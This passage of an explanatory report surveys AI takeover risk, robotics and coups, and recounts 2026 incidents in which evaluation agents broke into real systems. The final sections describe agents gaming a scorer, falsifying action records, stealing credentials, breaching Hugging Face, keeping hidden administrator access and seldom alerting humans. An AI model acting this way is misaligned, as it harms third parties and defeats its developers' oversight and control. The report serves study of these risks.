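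Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because each probability is conditional on the premises before it, but those conditions are hard to imagine properly. To judge how likely it is that power-seeking AI would disempower all of humanity, one has to picture a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions. In that world, AI is probably stronger, or governments are weaker, than most people now expect. Someone who pictures today's world instead will set the probability too low.

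The number of steps can also affect the final probability. Many people hesitate to give any uncertain claim more than 90%. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, but splitting the same argument into twelve steps at 90% each lowers the result to 28% without any new evidence. A catastrophe could also happen in a way the steps don't cover.

The argument for multiplying is that a takeover depends on every step, even when nobody writes the steps down. Someone asked directly for the chance of an AI takeover may think of one vivid story and overlook how many things have to go right for the AI. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, which again gave about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He admits that he was already used to the longer version, so this isn't much of a check.

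Multiplying the conditional probabilities is legitimate if they are good estimates, but Carlsmith says his are rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree. Someone who thinks the progress of 2026 has made the first premise nearly certain can replace 65% with 95%, which raises the result from about 5% to about 7.5%. To raise it much further, that person would have to persuade Carlsmith to change his estimates about alignment or people's ability to respond, and faster chips or higher benchmark scores don't settle either question.

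### Losing power slowly

Carlsmith and Bostrom worry that AI systems might try to take power, perhaps suddenly and after a period of pretending to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which whole societies come to depend on AI the way the hospital depended on its night-shift robots.

They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. About 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies need customers who earn wages, governments need taxpayers, and strikes hurt because they stop work.

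If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, people would lose much of that influence. Companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would fall behind competitors that let AI decide. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of that money lobbying against rules to protect the remaining workers, so people's economic losses would make it harder for them to defend themselves through politics.

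Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on dividends or state payments, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions and the economy increasingly serves aims that have little to do with people. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities, even though the world looks rich by standard measures.

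A sudden takeover requires an AI system with the wrong goals and the ability to defeat people who resist, but gradual disempowerment could happen without either. Even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked, competition between the owners could produce a result that none of them wanted, so aligning every system with its user wouldn't be enough to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor find slow adoption reassuring, and it would give people more time to act, but it is also how gradual disempowerment would happen. A failed coup by an AI would alarm people, but they might mistake the early stages of gradual disempowerment for an economic boom.

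People could notice and object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. There are already signs of resistance. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country or company that holds back may lose out to those that don't, so resistance would have to be coordinated across much of the world.

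The argument that people would lose influence is stronger than the argument that the loss would be permanent. Voters could tax AI profits and share the money while they still had the power to do so, and a government that regretted its dependence on AI could try to reverse it. People would also keep more power if machines had not taken over physical work, because a society that still needed farmers, electricians and soldiers would have to respond if they refused to work.

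## What robots would add to a takeover, by an AI or by people

Every ruler depends on other people. A dictator who orders a curfew needs police officers to enforce it, and the officers need farmers to feed them and engineers to keep the lights on. If enough of these people refuse, he loses power. An AI system that seized power today would also depend on people to mine ore, repair power lines and make chips. Robots could one day do that work and enforce those orders, and a refusal by soldiers or electricians might then no longer stop a dictator or an AI.

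### Ruling people and doing without them

An AI wouldn't need a body to gain influence. The routes to power that Carlsmith lists, such as hacking, making money and persuading people, all work over an internet connection. An AI that controlled a government's money and communications could leave the physical work to people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while depending on people for key physical tasks.

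Surviving without people is much harder for an AI, which needs electricity all the time and replacement chips every few years. People run the power stations, so an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, according to the research group AI Impacts. The Sociable reports that RAND, a US research organisation, lists four things an AI would need to drive humanity extinct: the goal of doing so, access to the computer systems that run important machinery, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. RAND's Michael Vermeer, writing in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, thinks extinction would be much harder to bring about than science fiction suggests.

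The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule by enslaving people, with no robots, but to rule a world without people it would need robots and factories that run independently of humans. These would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and people who saw the construction could attack before it was finished. People would have much less protection if companies had already built the robots and factories for commercial reasons.

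### When AI could keep itself going

Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI systems that, with the robots and factories they run, could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Her test imagines that every human has died of a plague. The AI systems would then have to repair the power stations and data centres they run on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up new buildings for the chips.

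Intelligence alone wouldn't be enough for an AI to take over. If people had kept robots out of the power stations, even a very capable AI might run out of electricity before it could build the robots it needed.

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defended the ten-year forecast against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

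Lee has been too optimistic about robots before. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where Starship's wheeled robots were delivering lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that thin profits, repairs and the human labour needed to look after the robots held them back, and he doesn't think they lacked any major hardware breakthrough.

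Lee expects repair to be an even bigger problem for humanoids. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out will never pay for itself. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

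Cotra asked whether people should extrapolate once production of good enough robots is doubling every year. Lee agreed that growth is fairly predictable once it has started, but didn't agree that it has started. The number of working robots also depends heavily on how long each one lasts, and so on repair. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint roughly forecasts, and double that every year, they will have shipped about 102 million by the end of 2036. About 77 million of those will be working then if each lasts two years, but only about one million if each lasts a week, even with 51 million shipped that year.

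Cotra thinks the robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If she is right, the growth in shipments is already the start of the trend. Lee thinks the bodies fall short as well, especially the hands.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how because they badly want more chips, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover much of it by reading the textbooks and experimenting.

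Robots may not be the only way for an AI to become self-sufficient. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI in a data centre directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. He points out that engineers can build airliners but are nowhere close to building an artificial bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one.

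Lee's examples are a good guide to how slowly robots spread when people do all the engineering, but a weaker guide if AI does much of it, as Cotra expects. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she predicts that within a couple of years AI will be able to make at least some progress in AI research without people. She expects that a couple of years after that, losing the AI would slow the research more than losing the people would, and that within another year people would only get in the way. She thinks the resulting AI could learn mining or chipmaking from far less data than today's systems need. But it would still have to wait for concrete to set and motors to wear out, so faster research may shorten Lee's timeline by less than she expects.

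Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. If they were cheap and reliable, people could make up for their clumsy hands by redesigning other machines, for instance with bigger knobs. Shipments have risen rapidly in 2026, but most of the new robots entertain people, serve researchers or record training data, so the increase doesn't yet show that humanoids can replace workers.

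### How much of the work needs hands

Binder, who argued that crude grippers could do most industrial work, has also estimated what work an economy that builds robots would need. He started with tables of what each American industry buys from the others and replaced the human workers with chips and robots. Consumer goods and most services then almost disappear, because an economy that only builds more machines doesn't need waiters or teachers. Most of the remaining work is in construction and heavy industry. He divided those jobs into tasks and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

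| Kind of work | Share of the labour | Examples | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No body needed | Over half | Paperwork, collecting data, coordinating a plant | AI on a server, though some tasks would simply disappear |
| Operating machines | 6% | Driving a truck, running a crane | Sensors on the machine and an AI to steer it |
| Perception | 8% | Reading an instrument, measuring a part | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
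| Manual work | 33% | Assembling parts, laying pipe, repairing pumps | Robot arms, mobile machines and some humanoids |

About half of the manual work is in factories, where builders can arrange everything to suit a robot. Another 32% is outdoors. The remaining 18%, or about 6% of all the labour, is mostly installation, maintenance and repair, which is harder because every breakdown is different. Binder guesses that today's machines would fail at only a few percent of the tasks, mainly routing floppy cables and working by feel in places nobody can see.

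Like his case for crude grippers, the estimate assumes an AI as capable as a human remote worker. He also admits that he hasn't checked the construction tasks one by one. The tables describe the American economy, so they may miss some of the hardest work, because most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

The last few percent of work still done by people also matters much more for an AI's survival than for growth. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million and machines take over 97% of the work, the AI would still depend on 900,000 people, who could go on strike.

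Binder proposes changing the equipment. Builders could lay cables where a robot can reach them, and a robot could swap out a whole broken module and repair it on a workbench. But he is asking how fast an economy could grow while people cooperate, and he expects them to do the hardest jobs during the several years it takes to build the new plants. An AI that seized power suddenly would start with the old plants, where fasteners are hidden inside cabinets, and the people who work there might refuse to help.

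### People with earpieces

An AI without robots could also use people to do physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI watches through the cameras and tells them exactly what to do. Because the AI supplies the expertise, an unskilled person could do a specialist's work in a chip factory.

Lee thinks this could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thinks it would take perhaps tens of millions of people, far more than the few thousand Cotra suggests might be enough alongside millions of robots. Even if robots did 99% of each job, people would have to do the rest in person, such as at a particular mine in Chile or in crawl spaces under buildings where cables need connecting.

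Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with this, but many of them might not know what they were part of. Delivery drivers already take instructions from an app, and an order to replace a pump looks the same whether it comes from a human manager or an AI that has seized power. An order to cut off a city's water would look different, and an AI giving instructions through an earpiece couldn't force anyone to obey it.

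How easily workers could resist an AI would largely depend on how many of them it needed. A million workers could bring it down by striking, and it would struggle to threaten or bribe them all. If it needed only a thousand, it might find enough people who were willing to help or afraid to refuse. Cotra therefore wants researchers to track how many people AI systems depend on and how quickly that number falls.

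### Turning other people's robots into weapons

An AI might also seize robots that other people had bought. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots, including driverless cars and drones as well as humanoids, may one day be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, which could be a hostile state or a misaligned AI.

In their most detailed scenario, robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the roads to emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to make them.

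An attack with hijacked robots would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't necessarily give the attacker control of anything. The robots would soon need charging and repairs, and the army would still be there afterward. The attack would help a takeover mainly if it kept the army busy while the attacker seized power somewhere else.

Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They advise makers to favour specialised designs, because a robot that can only unload boxes is a poor weapon, and suggest that governments ban some combinations of abilities. They worry most about human-level AI in a robot that moves easily, has dexterous hands and carries its own computer. But manufacturers are trying to build this kind of humanoid, and Vermeer and colleagues concede that almost any such restriction on abilities could make a country less competitive.

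### Soldiers who can say no

Robots could help a person seize power more directly by replacing soldiers who might refuse to take part. In August 1991, hardliners attempting a coup sent tanks into Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's elite unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

People plotting a coup have always needed many others to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, perhaps even one person, could seize power, even in an established democracy.

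The simplest way to use robots in a takeover would be for a head of state to procure military robots that obey him personally. He might argue that an emergency leaves no time for a long chain of command. Robots that followed his every order would not refuse to fire on a crowd.

A secret loyalty to someone inside an AI company would be harder to notice. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that AI systems that help to build their successors could pass the loyalty on. An army might then buy robots that already had this loyalty, even though no human engineer had put it there.

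A small group could also keep the best AI for itself. The group would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while its opponents had only ordinary ones.

A plot that involves fewer people is also easier to keep secret. Suppose each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet. With 100 people, the chance that nobody talks is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. With five people and a large number of obedient machines, it is about 77%. Real plotters choose people they trust and tell most of their soldiers very little, so large plots are more likely to stay secret than in this example. The plotters also may not need the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a few battalions have been enough in the past when other forces stayed out of the way.

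They recommend that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also recommend that outside auditors check the systems for secret loyalties, and that armies buy from several suppliers so that no single company's model runs every weapon.

In October 2025, on a call with investors about Tesla's results, Elon Musk raised the question of who controls the robots. He said he didn't "feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted" (Fore, 2025, *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*). His proposed pay plan, which shareholders approved that November, could raise his stake in Tesla from 13% to nearly 29%. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he said he wanted a strong influence over the robots rather than control, and "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

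In context, Musk probably used "army" to mean a large number of humanoid workers, and nothing he said suggests he was planning a coup. But his safeguard works only if the robots obey whoever legally runs the company. If they were secretly loyal to one executive, he would still control them after the shareholders fired him.

### The robots already at war

Most ground robots that armies use today are small vehicles on wheels or tracks rather than humanoids. Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority of these missions were to carry supplies, because aerial drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary trucks.

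Some ground robots also attack. In late October, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 of them towards Russian positions near Lyman. Eighteen carried two grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight were loaded with explosives, according to the Russian account in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). Russian sources say drones destroyed all 28. Axe's Ukrainian-language report *Роботи замість піхоти* (2026) calls this the war's largest confirmed attack by ground robots, but Defence24 had found no confirmation from the Ukrainian command as of 6 November.

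Other attacks seem to have gone better. In September, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said drones had dropped explosive robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. UNN's *Ukraine used combat robots against the Russian army in Donbas* (2026) reports that the robots then moved "independently" and searched for targets. That may only mean no soldiers went with them, since Defence24 says human operators fired other robots' weapons in the same campaign.

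These machines still have limited autonomy. In November a Ukrainian unit reported that a robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres by itself, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026), but soldiers had scanned the whole route with a laser beforehand to build a 3D model. The robots are also easy to destroy. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) puts Russia's losses in August at more than 500.

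Axe explains that Ukraine relies on robots because it is short of tens of thousands of trained infantry. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said the army would receive 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026. An army that uses robots because it can't find enough soldiers is also learning to fight without soldiers, although nobody is building these robots for a coup.

For now, a commander who wanted to attack his own capital with these robots would still need people to steer, load, charge and repair them. Any of these people could refuse, though operators may find it easier to obey an order to fire when they see the victims only on a screen. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about losing the check that such refusals provide. It would disappear only once the robots could choose their own routes and targets and one person could command hundreds of them.

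### Whether obedient machines would be enough

Human soldiers aren't a very reliable check on the people who command them. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and his troops went in anyway. Robots that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect people better than conscripts who are afraid of being shot for disobedience. But while no general can remove his soldiers' consciences, whoever controls the robots' software could make every robot stop refusing such orders overnight.

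Opponents would probably have robots too. A plotter who controlled one army's machines might face the police, the navy or a foreign government with machines of their own. This is a good reason to buy robots from several suppliers, but doing so wouldn't help much if all the suppliers used the same underlying model.

Seizing power would also be easier than keeping a country running. Armies may automate fighting long before anyone automates mines and hospitals, which would leave a ruler with loyal robots safe from a mutiny but not from a general strike. The ruler could use the robots to force people back to work, as dictators have done with soldiers. But forced workers can still work slowly or badly, or commit sabotage, which is much easier in a chip factory than in a field.

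The plotter would also have to trust his robots more than any dictator has had to trust his generals. A ruler who has replaced his soldiers with robots has nobody to send if the robots stop obeying him, whereas a general who suspects another can appeal to the soldiers. Rather than overthrow a government itself, an AI with its own aims might help an ambitious person do so and then ignore his orders.

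## What AI systems have done beyond their instructions so far

AI agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions in 2026, several times by breaking into real computer systems. None of these incidents involved a humanoid robot or came close to a takeover, but they are the best evidence so far of what capable agents do when they have tools, plenty of time and a task they can't complete as intended.

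The most serious case began as a test of hacking ability at OpenAI and ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on it. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of about 1,300 agents.

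### From a hacking test to Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counts as failure.

OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open access to the internet. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

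Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. The test's developers didn't intend this, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is enough to break in.

On 8 July one agent found that it could leave messages for other agents in a service they all used to download software. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

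The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a second check would examine how they had got the flag, so they spent days trying to fool that check. Some tried to falsify the records of their actions, and others tried to swap the target software for an easier version. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments to coordinate the work.

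Some agents turned to Hugging Face for clues about the scoring. On 10 July one of them found that working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts were exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, running code on 41 servers, taking full control of at least one machine and downloading four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

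The attack ended before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that the attacker was its own agents until 20 July, 12 days after the first message.

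OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the download service as a message board. They decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that someone had gained administrator rights over the service. They took it offline, closed the gaps they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for such incidents hadn't understood how significant the agents' messages were.

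Stix and colleagues describe three degrees of loss of control, and the break-in was a deviation, the mildest of them. The damage looks far below their $1.4 billion threshold, and the two companies regained control of their systems. But the break-in was near the serious end of the deviation category because the agents' developer took almost two weeks to notice it. It was arguably a loss of control under the EU Code's broader definition, since OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents.

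### What the agents were trying to get

Most evidence about these models' motives comes from the reasoning they write out before they act. When investigators say that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are describing that text, which may not capture everything that shaped its behavior.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period. Of these, 97 aimed to learn about the scorer or get access to it, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 had a broader interest in credentials and infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to understand the scorer, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on finding the solutions. The difference is small, since either would have helped the agents cheat, and Wijk and colleagues admit that the two motives were often hard to separate.

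The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them wrote. Another noted this but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. One agent declined to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

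Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. They volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or make their task impossible to finish. In one case the coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the agent agreed. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive, although many of the volunteers were giving up little because they had little working time left or thought they had already failed.

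The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set its dates, agreed its seven questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the published version. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They found that its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The timeline is more reliable than the account of motives because it also draws on the records of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

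### Claude's break-ins and other cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Six runs were affected, or about one in 23,500, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

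Claude's task in these tests was to hack fictional targets in a closed environment, but it broke into real companies' systems instead. Valverde (2026) explains in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the models with internet access. Anthropic attributes the incidents to this mistake and not to any deliberate attempt to escape.

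According to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, the three models involved (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research prototype) each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The missing barrier can't fully explain what they did, because on its own it should have led all three to react in much the same way.

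The earliest of these break-ins happened in April and went undiscovered for about three months. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Anthropic told them what had happened and suspended its cyber tests. These incidents were also deviations. They were smaller than the attack on Hugging Face but harder to spot, probably because they involved only six of 141,006 runs rather than hundreds of agents on a company's servers.

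Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. This rate probably isn't comparable with Anthropic's far lower one, because an agent can break a rule without reaching a real company. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

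### Pauses, repairs and a shelved model

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July. Six days later it found another version from the same family still in use and shut that down too. It also stopped training the research model and the models derived from it.

In the longer term, OpenAI plans to isolate its test environments better, monitor agents' written reasoning, change how it trains models and handle incidents through one central process. It is also building a tool that lets staff stop every test of a given type at once. This tool could matter most if agents misbehave again, because in June the staff on call had the evidence and let the run continue.

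In August OpenAI paused part of its training of new models for two weeks. But on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

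Anthropic also paused some training, tightened its security and reorganised, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, which suggests that competition doesn't always stop developers from correcting their systems. But the companies acted after their agents had broken into other people's computers. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering the administrator-level break-in of early July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within the week.

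OpenAI argues that its public products are much safer than the agents in the test. It repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its coding product uses, and its preliminary results show that the models' tendency to attack computers outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Even if that holds up, 1% of the 700 attackers would be seven agents, though so few might never have found one another.

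### How strong the evidence from experiments is

Before 2026, nearly all the evidence for dangerous behavior came from experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) graded 19 of the experimental studies. The grades reflect how well each study showed that AI systems have eight properties that writers on loss of control think would contribute to it.

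Three of the researchers independently scored every study on three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity** is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure. A model that recognises a test question may have memorised it, which is different from understanding its own situation.
- **Content validity** is whether the test covers the whole property. Winning a short debate is only one part of persuasion.
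- **External validity** is whether the result would hold outside the experiment, with real users and real systems.

The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A study's evidence counted as speculative if it received even one "insufficient". If most scores were "proceed with caution", the property was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the study's findings. A rating of highly plausible or highly implausible required a majority of "reasonable" scores. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property.

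| Property | What the AI system would do | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plan and pursue goals by itself | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copy itself and keep the copies running | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursue a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Change people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
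| Reward hacking | Earn a high score without doing what the developer wanted | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resist being switched off | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Understand what it is and whether it is in a test | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Mislead people to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Their overall verdict on loss of control is also "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength of the evidence. There is some support for the danger, but the studies have serious weaknesses, so the rating can't be converted into a probability such as 5% or 50%.

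External validity, or how well results apply outside the test, was the most common weakness, and no study scored "reasonable" on it. Better research may not fix this for the most dangerous abilities. The most realistic test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet and evade capture would be to let it try, which no responsible laboratory would do. The evidence could therefore stay weak until a model shows the ability in an accident.

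The verdicts also depend on how strict the graders are. Uuk and colleagues found that with stricter scoring, only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible, while with more generous scoring, both strategic deception and agency would become highly plausible. The verdict was still only "weakly plausible" even though they had favoured influential studies, which tend to have striking results and so should have made the danger look better supported.

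A bigger problem is that the assessment covers AI systems available up to mid-2025, about a year before the attack on Hugging Face. The 2026 incidents fill some of the gaps in the experiments, because the servers and victims were real. They add most to the evidence for agency and reward hacking, since agents worked for days on an elaborate plan to cheat. The assessment's verdict on situational awareness now looks out of date, because agents worked out that copies of themselves were running at the same time and reasoned about how OpenAI would score them, although they got the scoring wrong. But the agents that accepted "permadeath" are little evidence of self-preservation.

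### A badly set task or a system that wants power?

Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. It may explain most of what happened in Anthropic's cases, because the models had instructions to hack and could reach real targets by mistake, but OpenAI's agents had to defeat several barriers first.

There is strong evidence that the agents did this because they were given impossible tasks. Tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((93 ÷ 22) ÷ (7 ÷ 78) ≈ 47).

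The tendency to look for ways around the rules began in training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site that had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the computer it was running on and used that control to change the time. The training system rewarded it because the post now showed the right time. Rewards like this one taught the agent to seize control of computers, though nobody had intended that. OpenAI found that such behavior became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

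This explanation is compatible with power-seeking. The agents collected credentials, internet access and administrator rights because these might help with the task, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted goal-directed systems would. A reader commenting on Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post about the attack suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful for that. This fits the evidence best, but it is only partly reassuring, since a more capable agent with a larger task might find much more power useful.

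The records from July only partly show whether an agent would stop gathering power once it had finished its task.

| What to observe | If the agent only wants to finish its task | If it wants lasting power | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its behavior on tasks it can solve | It mostly stays within the rules | It still tries to break out | The board was mostly about unsolved tasks |
| What it does after getting the score it wants | It stops | It keeps gathering access | Unknown, the leading agents stopped before they could finish |
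| How it uses access the task doesn't need | It ignores it | It keeps or extends it | Agents gained administrator rights on 13 July, and the investigators don't know how they used them |
| Whom it tries to deceive | The scorer | The people who could stop it | Mostly the scorer, though some agents gave harmful uploads to Hugging Face innocent descriptions |
| What it does when people cut off its access | It waits or tries another way to do the task | It protects a way back in | Some agents waited for access to return |

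The last row is less reassuring when events before and after the attack are included. In June an agent had created a lasting administrator account for itself, and on 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. On 19 July agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Such accounts and keys would be useful to an agent seeking lasting power, but also to one that might need the access again for its task.

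Experiments could test whether a badly set task explains the model's behavior. Researchers could give the same model only solvable tasks, tell it partway through that it had already passed, or leave useless administrator credentials where it would find them. If it kept expanding its access after being told it had passed, a badly set task would no longer be a good explanation. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run these experiments because OpenAI had locked the research model away, a sensible safety measure that also left the model's motive unresolved. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and study their training data.

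Even these experiments could miss a model that behaved well only during testing. In July, the agents wrote openly about cheating and left records of their rule-breaking that their developer could read. Cotra calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. A more capable system that sought power might leave investigators much less evidence.

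## Whether a robot could always be switched off

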